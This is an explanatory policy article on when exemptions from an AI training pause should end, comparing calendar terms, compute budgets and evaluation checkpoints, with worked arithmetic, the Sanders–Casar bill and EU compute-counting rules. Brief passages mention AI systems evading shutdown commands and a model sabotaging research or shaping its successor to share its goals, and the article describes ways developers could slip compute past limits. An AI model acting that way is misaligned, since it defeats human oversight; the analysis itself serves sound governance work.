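# When an Exemption from an AI Training Pause Should End: Calendar Date, Compute Budget or Capability Evaluation

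## What an exemption from a training pause permits, and when it runs out

A training pause is a ban, in a law or a treaty, on training artificial intelligence models above a stated level. It ends on a set date or when some condition is met. Training gives a model its abilities. A developer runs a vast quantity of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes the weights slightly at each step to improve the model's output. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, which makes them expensive and hard to hide. The proposals discussed here apply only to these runs.

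An exemption is permission to carry out a specified training run that the pause would otherwise forbid. A government could have several reasons to grant one. Safety researchers may need a new model to test a control method that older models are too weak to challenge. A developer may be halfway through a run when the law takes effect. A government may also want a model for medicine or science badly enough to accept some risk. Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsors an American bill for a pause, acknowledges that AI has value in those fields, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A regulator that expects training to resume eventually may prefer to let it resume one run at a time.

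Under a national law, exemptions would probably come from an agency with the power to inspect a developer's premises and stop the work. Under a treaty, an international body could issue exemptions, or each member state could issue them to its own companies and report them to the other members. If states issue their own, the government that grants an exemption may also profit from the model, so the other members will want an end point they can check from outside.

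As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction is known to have adopted a training pause with exemptions of this kind. The current example is a bill in the US Congress that has not passed.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, a distinction also made in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sanders' office released on September 3. The ban covers artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that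 can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers a wider class, which the sponsors call advanced AI.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the fullest press account of the pause in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training of a working model), or deploy one that was still unreleased. The pause would generally cover any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The department's secretary would adjust this threshold every year.

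That figure comes from press reports, since Sanders and Casar's summary contains no number. A second Hong Kong outlet, HK01, also gives 10²⁵ in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, writes "more than" where The Standard has "at least", which would matter only for a training run planned to stop exactly at the threshold. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes the threshold as "adaptable and rolling" and reports that only the secretary's office could update it. Another American bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines advanced AI by training above 10²⁶ operations, ten times as much, and also lets a secretary propose a new definition.

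Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company building advanced AI would need a federal charter and would have to open its systems, staff and facilities to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the company would need government authorization to develop or distribute a qualifying model, and separate approval before the model could be deployed. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says this approval would come after the pause, once the new rules exist.

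Scripps News reports that a company that broke the law could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. These press accounts and the sponsors' summary describe a pause that would end when a condition is met, but none of them gives a term for a charter or a permit, or mentions an exemption during the pause. It is unclear whether the bill's text sets a term for either.

The permanent ban would also limit any permission the department granted. HK01 reports that the ban extends to systems that show precursors of superintelligence, including evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursively improving themselves. A model can acquire such abilities partway through training, so a run could begin lawfully and become unlawful later, whatever date or compute limit the permit specified.

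Both versions of the bill went to committee. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterm elections. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original House sponsors, called for the party to put a pause at the top of its agenda on its first day in control. TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January. The White House remains opposed. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, and the president can veto the bill if Congress passes it.

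### What happens in a training run

A training run begins with a general stage called pretraining. The model's weights start as random numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, then software measures the error and makes a small change to each weight that would have reduced it. After trillions of words, the model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant. In the next stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens the behaviour that scores highly.

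Post-training can add abilities that the pretrained model lacked, so a pause on pretraining alone would leave developers a major way to build stronger models. The Sanders–Casar pause would cover both stages, because it also bars modifying and fine-tuning models. An exemption has to state just as clearly which stages it covers. Otherwise a developer could finish pretraining before the exemption expires and keep improving the model afterwards, arguing that the permitted "training run" was over.

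Throughout the run, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights, which engineers call checkpoints. Chips fail often in a large cluster, and a snapshot lets the run restart from the last save instead of from the beginning. Snapshots also mean that stopping a run seldom destroys the work already done. If an exemption ends on day 80, the developer still has the model from that day, can test it, and can resume training if the regulator later agrees. The developer loses time and bears the cost of idle chips. The regulator has to decide what the developer may do with the snapshot in the meantime, because a model that has had two-thirds of its training may already be capable.

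### How to measure a run

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, meaning additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the rate at which chips perform these operations. Both American bills also count integer operations, presumably so that a developer cannot get under the threshold by switching to a different number format.

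Three quantities determine the total:

**total compute (FLOP) = number of chips × useful FLOP/s per chip × seconds**

The word "useful" is needed because no chip trains a model at its rated peak, since chips have to wait for data and for one another. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that uses 40% of that peak for the model's arithmetic contributes 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s.

The chapters that follow test every kind of exemption on one hypothetical run. A developer has 25,000 chips, each delivering 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. Together they perform

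25,000 × 4×10¹⁴ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run lasts about 116 days. This assumes that the cluster works at a constant rate, with no breakdowns or stops for testing.

At that rate the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 10⁶ seconds, on its twelfth day. If the reported threshold is right, a developer who stopped on day 11 and did no more to the model would have stayed outside the Sanders–Casar pause, while one who finished the run would have used ten times the threshold. The complete run would fall just outside the 2025 bill's definition of advanced AI, because it uses exactly 10²⁶ FLOP and the definition requires "greater than" that amount.

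### Term, expiry, renewal and revocation

An exemption's term is how long it lasts, in whatever unit the law uses. Expiry is the end the regulator sets in advance. Renewal means granting the exemption again after it expires, and revocation means withdrawing it before then.

Expiry and revocation both stop the run, but only revocation requires the regulator to act. To revoke an exemption, a regulator has to notice a problem, gather evidence, reach a decision and perhaps defend it in court, all while the training continues. When an exemption expires, the developer has to make the case for extending it. This is the main reason to give an exemption a term, and why a charter that a company can lose only for breaking the rules is weaker than one that also expires.

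People who argue about how long an exemption should last often mix several questions, including which unit to use (days, FLOP, or stages that end in a test) and how much of that unit to allow. A 12-day exemption and a 120-day exemption share a unit but differ greatly in what they allow, while 120 days and 10²⁶ FLOP come to nearly the same length for the hypothetical run. Objecting that 120 days is too generous is therefore not an objection to using calendar dates.

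An exemption's term may end before the regulator has decided on the developer's application, because it is still reading the application or has no staff to read it. The law can make the work stop until the regulator allows it to resume (a hold point), or let the work continue unless the regulator objects within a set time (an objection rule). If an overworked agency did not respond, work under a 120-day exemption would stop after day 120 with a hold point but continue with an objection rule.

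### The end of an exemption and the end of the pause

The end of a pause is a separate question from the end of an exemption within it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a pause set by treaty would end, using the example of an agreement that caps the compute of a training run, as in a draft by Scher and colleagues. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap, from a termination condition, which definitively ends the agreement. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveys, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, sets criteria for voiding the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave while the goal is still unmet.

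Finke recommends a fixed period, with a right of withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. After that period, an organisation founded at its start specifies the conditions for safe development. A fixed date has good precedent, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But developers who are sure the states will not renew the limit can spend the wait preparing a larger effort, and everyone with a stake in the outcome knows when to lobby.

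These arguments apply only partly to exemptions, because inaction has the opposite effect. If nobody acts, the end of a pause makes training legal for everyone, while the end of an exemption makes it illegal for the developer who held it, unless the law contains an objection rule. A legislature that doubts it can decide on time, and fears a dangerous model more than a delayed one, has reason to want short exemptions and a pause with no automatic end. The Sanders–Casar pause comes close to having no automatic end. It would last until a department had been staffed and had written its rules, and Congress could prolong it indefinitely by withholding the money. Developers would then have strong reason to press for exemptions.

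Finke's criteria for a good relaxation condition are more directly useful. The condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the risk has fallen, and verifiable, meaning that all parties can agree whether someone has met it. Finke observes that these criteria generally conflict, and the same is true for exemptions. Anyone can verify a date, but it gives no information about the model. Testing the model addresses the danger itself but leaves far more room for dispute. Finke also ranks preserving sovereignty above verifiability, because a state that feels trapped may break the treaty. This matters little when a national regulator exempts a company, but much more when a treaty body exempts a state.

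What the pause covers can also change during an exempted run. If the secretary raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ on day 60 of the hypothetical run, the run would no longer need an exemption. The exemption's expiry and any inspection or testing duties the regulator had attached would then lose their effect, unless the law preserved them. A state could also withdraw from a treaty during a run. Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months. The hypothetical run takes about as long, so if a state announced its withdrawal on the day one of its companies began an exempted run, the treaty would stop binding it at about the time the model was complete.

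### The exemptions under comparison

Suppose that a regulator is willing to let the hypothetical run begin during a pause. It could write the permission in any of these ways:

- **120 days.** The developer may train until 120 days have passed, however much or little the chips have done by then. With no interruptions the run finishes about four days early. A developer who kept the chips going to the last day would reach about 1.04×10²⁶ FLOP.
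- **10²⁶ FLOP.** The developer may train until the chips have performed 10²⁶ operations on the run. This compute budget runs out on day 116 if all goes to plan, and later if the cluster breaks down or slows.
- **Up to the next evaluation.** The developer may train until an evaluation checkpoint, a point at which testers examine the model for dangerous capabilities, and may continue only if the result supports a new approval. The regulator can fix the place of the first checkpoint in advance, but nobody can say on day 1 whether the run will reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

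## Exemptions that end on a calendar date

A date-based exemption ends on a calendar date. The law can set that date as a number of days from a starting event, as in the 120-day exemption, or it can name a latest completion date, such as 30 April 2027, and leave the start open. American nuclear regulation uses both methods, the first in a reactor's 40-year operating licence and the second in a construction permit. A waiting period has the reverse effect, because it forbids a step until a set number of days has passed.

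The wording of the time limit matters when a run starts late. Suppose the regulator grants a 120-day exemption on 1 January 2027, but a delivery problem keeps the developer from starting until 1 February. If the 120 days run from the grant, the exemption ends with 30 April, leaving 89 days of training, enough for about 7.7×10²⁵ FLOP. A latest completion date of 30 April has the same result. If the 120 days run from the first training step, the exemption lasts until the end of May and the developer loses no training time. However, somebody then has to establish when the first step took place, and the developer could hold the exemption unused for years unless the law also sets a date by which the run must begin.

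### What a date secures

Everyone can read a calendar, but it is harder to know whether a developer has stopped by the date, or when it started.

For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins. The post also mentions some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A law on exemptions could similarly require a signed notice of the first training step, with penalties for a false one. Inspectors could then check the notice against the cluster's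 records.

If an exemption ends on a set date with a hold point, someone has to look at the run even when nothing alarming has happened. This matters because some problems will not show up in the reports a developer chooses to file.

The last argument for dates is that the basis for an approval becomes outdated. A regulator allows a run based on beliefs about what 10²⁶ FLOP can produce, how well the developer guards its weights and what other models can already do, all of which change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's capability progress had almost doubled in pace over a year, mainly through the company's use of its own AI, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot check the figure. If it is right, about as much changes at Anthropic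 in 120 days now as in 240 days a year earlier. A calendar term limits how old the regulator's beliefs can get, and the regulator can shorten the term for new exemptions if progress speeds up.

### More chips in the same number of days

An end date alone doesn't limit how much compute a developer uses, so it favours whichever developer can buy the most hardware. In the hypothetical run, 25,000 chips provide about 1.04×10²⁶ FLOP over the 120-day exemption. If the developer installs 50,000 chips and they work together equally well, the total rises to about 2.07×10²⁶ FLOP, and the run passes its planned 10²⁶ on day 58. Doubling the cluster after day 60 gives about 1.56×10²⁶ FLOP. Better software that raises the useful share of each chip's peak from 40% to 50% gives 1.30×10²⁶ with no new chips. With any of these changes, the developer still keeps to its 120 days but trains a larger model than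 the regulator had in mind.

The best reply is to cap the rate of computation as well. A cap in FLOP/s turns a date into a compute ceiling:

**maximum compute (FLOP) = capped rate (FLOP/s) × term (seconds)**

A year has about 3.16×10⁷ seconds, so a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s held for a year allows about 3.2×10²⁶ FLOP. Over 120 days the same cap allows 1.04×10²⁶ FLOP, even if the developer buys another 25,000 chips.

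*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements. Two of the proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, have a strict rate cap, above which the activity is prohibited. Both also cap total training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. The table below shows the total compute each rate cap would allow if it applied to a training run.

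| Proposal | Strict rate cap | Most compute in 120 days | Most compute in a year | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 1.04×10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2×10²⁶ FLOP | about 1,157 days |
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1.04×10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2×10²⁷ FLOP | about 116 days |

Under Miotti and colleagues' figures, a developer would need more than three years at full speed to reach the cap on total compute, so a one-year exemption would be the tighter limit. Under Aguirre's figures, the developer would reach the cap in less than four months, so a one-year term would do little except limit how old the approval could get. The hypothetical run operates at exactly the lower of the two rate caps. Both proposals also require a licence at speeds well below the prohibited level, starting at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Miotti and colleagues and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for Aguirre.

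The table applies only if the caps cover training. Koopmanschap and Barten classify them as limits on "processing speed", without separating caps on training from caps on inference (running a finished model). A cap on inference limits how fast a model can work or how many copies can run at once. It doesn't limit training compute, so multiplying it by the length of an exemption would not give a training limit. A legislature that borrowed either number would have to state that the cap covers training.

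The law would also have to specify whether it caps the chips' rated speed or their useful speed. The 25,000 chips in the hypothetical run have a combined rated peak of 2.5×10¹⁹ FLOP/s but deliver 10¹⁹. If the law capped the rated peak at 10¹⁹, the developer could use only 10,000 of them and would complete about 4.1×10²⁵ FLOP in 120 days. That rule is much stricter than the same cap on useful speed, but an inspector can enforce it by counting chips and reading their specifications. A cap on useful speed fits the compute ceiling more closely, but it requires the inspector to measure what the chips are doing.

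Power consumption offers a rough check on either version. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. The chips in the hypothetical run have roughly the same rated speed as an H100, so the cluster would draw around 25 megawatts, and doubling it would add another 25. That increase would be hard to miss at a declared site, but an undeclared second site would be harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can mostly find facilities of 10,000 H100s or more that nobody has tried to hide, though they caution that this figure rests on a single analysis. Detection gets much worse below that size. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would raise the hypothetical run's rate by 40%, provided the developer could link the two sites well enough to train one model.

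Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even larger sites, with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, could be deliberately hidden. A company would have to keep such a site secret from its own government and rely on its staff to stay silent. A state that issues exemptions to its own companies could help them hide it, so a rate cap gives less assurance under a treaty than under a national law.

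### Outages, haste and the nearly finished model

The rate cap fixes the size of the model but leaves the developer with a deadline. The hypothetical run needs 115.7 of its 120 days, so the cluster has to be working more than 96% of the time. If breakdowns stop the cluster for 10% of the time, the run will have used about 9.3×10²⁵ FLOP when the exemption expires and will need until day 129 to finish.

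The law could extend the exemption by the length of each outage, but then nobody could tell from the calendar when it ends. The regulator would also have to check the cluster's logs to confirm that each reported outage was real, which is much of the work a compute budget requires. It is simpler to combine a longer term with the rate cap. With 150 days at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a developer who loses 10% of the time to outages finishes about three weeks early. No developer can exceed 1.30×10²⁶ FLOP, so the regulator accepts a possible overshoot of 30% but avoids disputes about outages.

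Haste is harder to cure because, as the deadline approaches, every hour the developer spends on tests or repairs is an hour of training lost, so it has reason to postpone both. Anthropic's delay gives an example of the work that could be postponed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei credited the delay with freeing staff for security and monitoring. The count is the company's own and does not show how serious the issues were. Still, a developer with four days to spare would be unlikely to look for them.

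A rate cap may even make developers rush more, because they can no longer make up for a week of testing by adding chips. The law can partly fix this by stopping the clock during tests that the regulator requires. Those stops are easy to verify, since the regulator orders the tests and its staff can attend. Voluntary precautions would still use up training time, which is another reason to make the term longer than the run needs.

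A developer that reaches day 120 with 93% of the planned compute spent will ask for nine more days, and its case will sound reasonable. If each chip costs $2 an hour, an assumed price, the idle cluster wastes $1.2 million a day. Its rivals also keep working. Amodei puts the gap between the leading American developers at a few months, according to Diario TI, so a developer could lose much of its lead in even a month spent waiting for a renewal. The developer can also fairly say that its current model is probably almost as capable as the finished one would be, and that refusing the last 7% adds little safety. American regulators have extended construction permits for half-built reactors in response to similar requests.

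If the regulator grants every such request, developers will learn to start runs that they cannot finish in time, and the date will stop limiting them. The regulator can guard against this with rules made in advance. Developers could be required to apply by day 90, when an uninterrupted run has used about 7.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves the regulator a month to decide while training continues lawfully. An extension could cover only the compute still missing from the approved plan, in this case about 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP, so that a developer cannot train a bigger model by running late. The law could also bar the regulator from counting money already spent as a reason to extend. Saved snapshots make this rule less harsh, because a refusal then delays the run without destroying four months' work.

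None of this removes the pressure altogether, because a developer that has been refused an extension still has an almost complete model and a strong interest in appealing. But it is better for the regulator to argue over nine days and a known quantity of compute than over an open-ended request to finish.

### Waiting periods proposed in 2026

The most prominent calendar rules of 2026 are waiting periods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation on frontier AI. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not design this rule for exemptions, because he opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

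Under the terms Diario TI describes, a developer that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Only companies at the frontier would have to comply.

This delays one use of a finished model and does not end a permission to train. If the hypothetical run finished on day 116, a 60-day wait would last until day 176 and a 90-day wait until day 206. The wait would not stop the developer from starting another training run designed by its human researchers with help from older models. The default is also the opposite of the one in an exemption with a hold point, because the developer may go ahead if the agency does nothing by day 176. Pressure over an extension also reverses, because here the developer wants the agency to keep the date unchanged.

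Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In the hypothetical run, that wait would end on day 130. The Straits Times reports that the company describes the rule as an experiment and may lengthen it over time. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. An agency enforcing a legal wait would also have to decide which research qualifies, probably through evaluators with access to the company's internal records.

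Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14-day waits hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days even if all research stopped during each one. Research would continue, though, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, take this into account. They added the waits to a model of AI takeoff made by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that model, 60-day waits delayed superintelligence by 126 days and 14-day waits by 37. The delays were this short because developers kept working with the best AI already in use, which was only slightly behind the one being held back.

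These figures come from a forecasting model whose assumptions nobody can yet test, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The mechanism behind them is more convincing. Waiting to use a new model slows research only by as much as that model would have sped it up compared with the previous one, so each wait has little effect when improvements are small and frequent. Amodei wrote in his first essay of gaining an extra year or two, whereas 126 days is about a third of a year.

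Other critics also consider the proposed waits too short. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site, reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called them "too fast". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible because making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Both critics object to the length of the wait, or to relying on it alone, and a legislature could meet Yoon's objection by setting a longer wait.

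In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had suggested, among other options, a rule that companies may use a model for AI research and development only if it finished training at least some number of months earlier, perhaps nine. For the hypothetical model, that would mean waiting until about day 390. The rule is mostly the same as Amodei's, but the wait is at least three times as long. The public would probably get access to new models before the developers' own research teams could use them, which would give everyone else some time to react. The longer wait would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The rule would slow progress most if AI systems turned out to speed up research a great deal, so someone who doubts that they will can accept it without expecting much of a slowdown.

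AI Futures Project expects auditors to enforce the lag by judging whether a model's work amounts to AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop those exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. The nine months are a best guess, and the group says it has not examined this option as closely as its main recommendations.

All these waits start when training ends, but developers often keep training a model after they start using it. If every round of post-training restarted a nine-month wait, a company that updated its model each month could never use the latest version for research. If only pretraining counted, the company could finish that stage early and spend the nine months making the model much stronger. A legislature could limit restarts to substantial gains in capability, but someone would then have to measure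 those gains.

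## Exemptions that end after a fixed amount of compute

A compute budget is the total number of operations that an exemption allows its holder to spend. Training uses it up and waiting does not. At any point in the run,

**compute left (FLOP) = compute budget − compute already spent**

and the exemption ends when nothing is left. With a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer in the hypothetical run has spent about 5.2×10²⁵ after 60 days of uninterrupted work. If a cooling failure then shuts the cluster for three weeks, the developer comes back to the same 4.8×10²⁵ that it had before.

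A fixed compute budget avoids several problems with calendar dates. Doubling the cluster ends the run sooner but gives the model no extra training, and a developer that loses time to breakdowns doesn't need an extension. A week of safety tests leaves the chips idle and may shrink the developer's lead, but it doesn't use up the budget. The regulator also knows the maximum size of the run it has approved without having to cap FLOP/s.

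The main argument for a compute budget is that it limits the most important input to AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) attributes recent advances in AI mainly to growth in training compute. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so limiting compute also roughly limits capability.

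### Thresholds and budgets

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, sets three thresholds. The last column below shows how soon the cluster in the hypothetical run would reach each one.

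| Threshold | Rule above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of models that predate the treaty | just under 3 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training | about 28 hours |

Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the highest, which is a tenth of the reported Sanders–Casar threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these models' weights are public and nobody can recall them, so the 10²³ limit is meant to prevent anyone from greatly improving the models.

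The group would prefer to limit what models can do, but it uses compute because a developer can estimate compute before training, while nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities. That is a good reason to use compute to decide which runs need permission, since that decision has to come before the run. It is a weaker reason to use compute to decide when permission ends, because by day 60 of the hypothetical run there is a partly trained model to test, even if imperfectly.

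Under the Sanders–Casar pause, a developer might need an exemption to exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and receive one that ends when it has used a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP. Errors in counting compute matter more for the budget than for the threshold. Most developers are so far below the threshold that a 20% error wouldn't change whether they need an exemption. But every exempted run gets closer to its budget limit as it trains, and 20% of 10²⁶ FLOP is 23 days of training on the hypothetical cluster.

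The draft treaty's closest equivalent to an exemption is a carve-out under which its technical body could authorise activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, including some training above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Article IV requires oversight of such training but doesn't specify when the permission ends. But the draft's rules for monitored runs already contain much of what a compute budget would need. Before training starts, the technical body receives the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors approve the run in writing. Making that estimate a binding limit would turn it into a budget.

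### What to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain in detail how to count the compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. The guidelines are not binding, and their method is meant to classify models rather than to decide when permission to train ends.

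The Commission counts compute that contributed to one model's capabilities. A budget should cover all the training-related work a developer does under the exemption. Otherwise a developer close to its limit could move work outside the count.

Training sometimes goes wrong, and engineers return to an earlier snapshot and try again. The annex to the guidelines has no specific rule for the discarded training. Its general principle is that developers should count compute that contributed to the model, which might exclude the discarded part. Suppose a developer uses 9×10²⁵ FLOP, saves a snapshot, then trains ten versions from it with 10²⁵ FLOP each and keeps the best. The surviving model has a training history of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the developer has used 1.9×10²⁶ and benefited from choosing among the ten versions. A budget should therefore count abandoned work, even though this penalises developers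 for honest failures.

**Experiments.** When counting a model's training compute, the European Commission leaves out exploratory research that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it. During a pause, any experiment above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would need its own exemption, but ten experiments just below it would together use almost as much compute as the hypothetical run. A regulator could give the developer a separate research allowance, perhaps a tenth of the main budget, so that small safety experiments wouldn't compete with training for compute. The regulator would also need a rule for research by AI systems, since the Commission's exclusion refers to lessons learned by humans.

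**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. If that text is not public, the Commission counts all the compute used to generate it, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. The Commission does not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could exploit this by publishing its data before training on it, so a budget should count the compute used to generate any data the developer generated itself, whether or not it is public.

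**Reinforcement learning.** The model's attempts at its training tasks also use compute. The Commission's rule on synthetic data appears to cover them, although the annex doesn't name them. The annex excludes the compute used to train separate reward models, which score the attempts. A budget would be simpler if it counted the attempts, the scoring and the training of the reward models, since the developer can shift work between them.

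In distillation, a new model learns to imitate an existing one, called its parent. The Commission does not add the compute that trained the parent to the new model's total. If the pause used the same counting rule, a developer that had used its whole budget of 10²⁶ FLOP could distil the result into a new model whose count starts near zero, then train that model almost to 10²⁵ FLOP without an exemption. A law could close this gap by adding the parent's compute to the new model's total, but it would have to distinguish deliberate distillation from training on public text that happens to include another model's output.

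**Merged models.** The Commission's rule is stricter here. A developer that combines the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, has to count the compute that produced them. Two models trained with 9×10²⁴ FLOP each are below 10²⁵ separately, but a model made by averaging their weights counts as 1.8×10²⁵. The same rule would work for a compute budget. An exempted developer that started from DeepSeek-V3 would have 3% of its 10²⁶ FLOP counted as used on the first day.

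**Later fine-tuning.** The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that companies modifying someone else's model come under the EU's provisions only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP, or 39 days on the hypothetical cluster. Scher and colleagues' limit for older models is more than 300 times lower. The EU uses its figure to decide when a modifier takes on a provider's duties, so it would be a poor guide to how much extra training is safe. An exemption should also state that successive rounds of fine-tuning add up, or a developer could split one large round into many small ones.

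A compute budget should not count testing, so that developers have no reason to run fewer safety tests to stay within it. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because they don't improve the model. If the developer later trains on the test results, the compute used for those tests should count.

### Checking the count

An inspector can estimate spending from the chips, by multiplying their number, useful speed and running time, or from the model. The European Commission accepts either method. For large language models that use all their parameters on each piece of text, the estimate from the model is

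**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments it is trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chip records show 1.3×10²⁶, the inspector should ask what the other 3×10²⁵ FLOP were used for.

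The two methods will rarely give exactly the same total. For example, developers often repeat some calculations to save memory, and the Commission doesn't count these repeats even though the chips perform them. The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, partly because developers may have to make them before training is complete. A 30% excess over a reported 10²⁶ FLOP is another 35 days of training. That is too much leeway for a budget, so the regulator would need to measure compute use during the run and set a narrower margin.

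Number formats could cause further disputes, because chips can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. Scher and colleagues also give no discount for shorter numbers, since they count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check a developer's account of its compute use. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Verifiers confirm the entries, partly by rerunning some of the work in a computing facility that all sides trust. The developer then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

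The last step is hard at this scale. The hypothetical run takes about 69 million chip-hours, and if verifiers can account for 95% of them, the remaining 5% is still enough for 5×10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit in the draft treaty and half the Sanders–Casar threshold. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of development, but that inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. Physical inspection should be easier for a national agency supervising one declared run than for rival states checking each other.

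Chips could also enforce the budget. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes licences that let a chip perform a set number of operations or work for a set time. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until an authority renews it. The authority can deliver a new licence on physical media, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later, which is a partial precedent.

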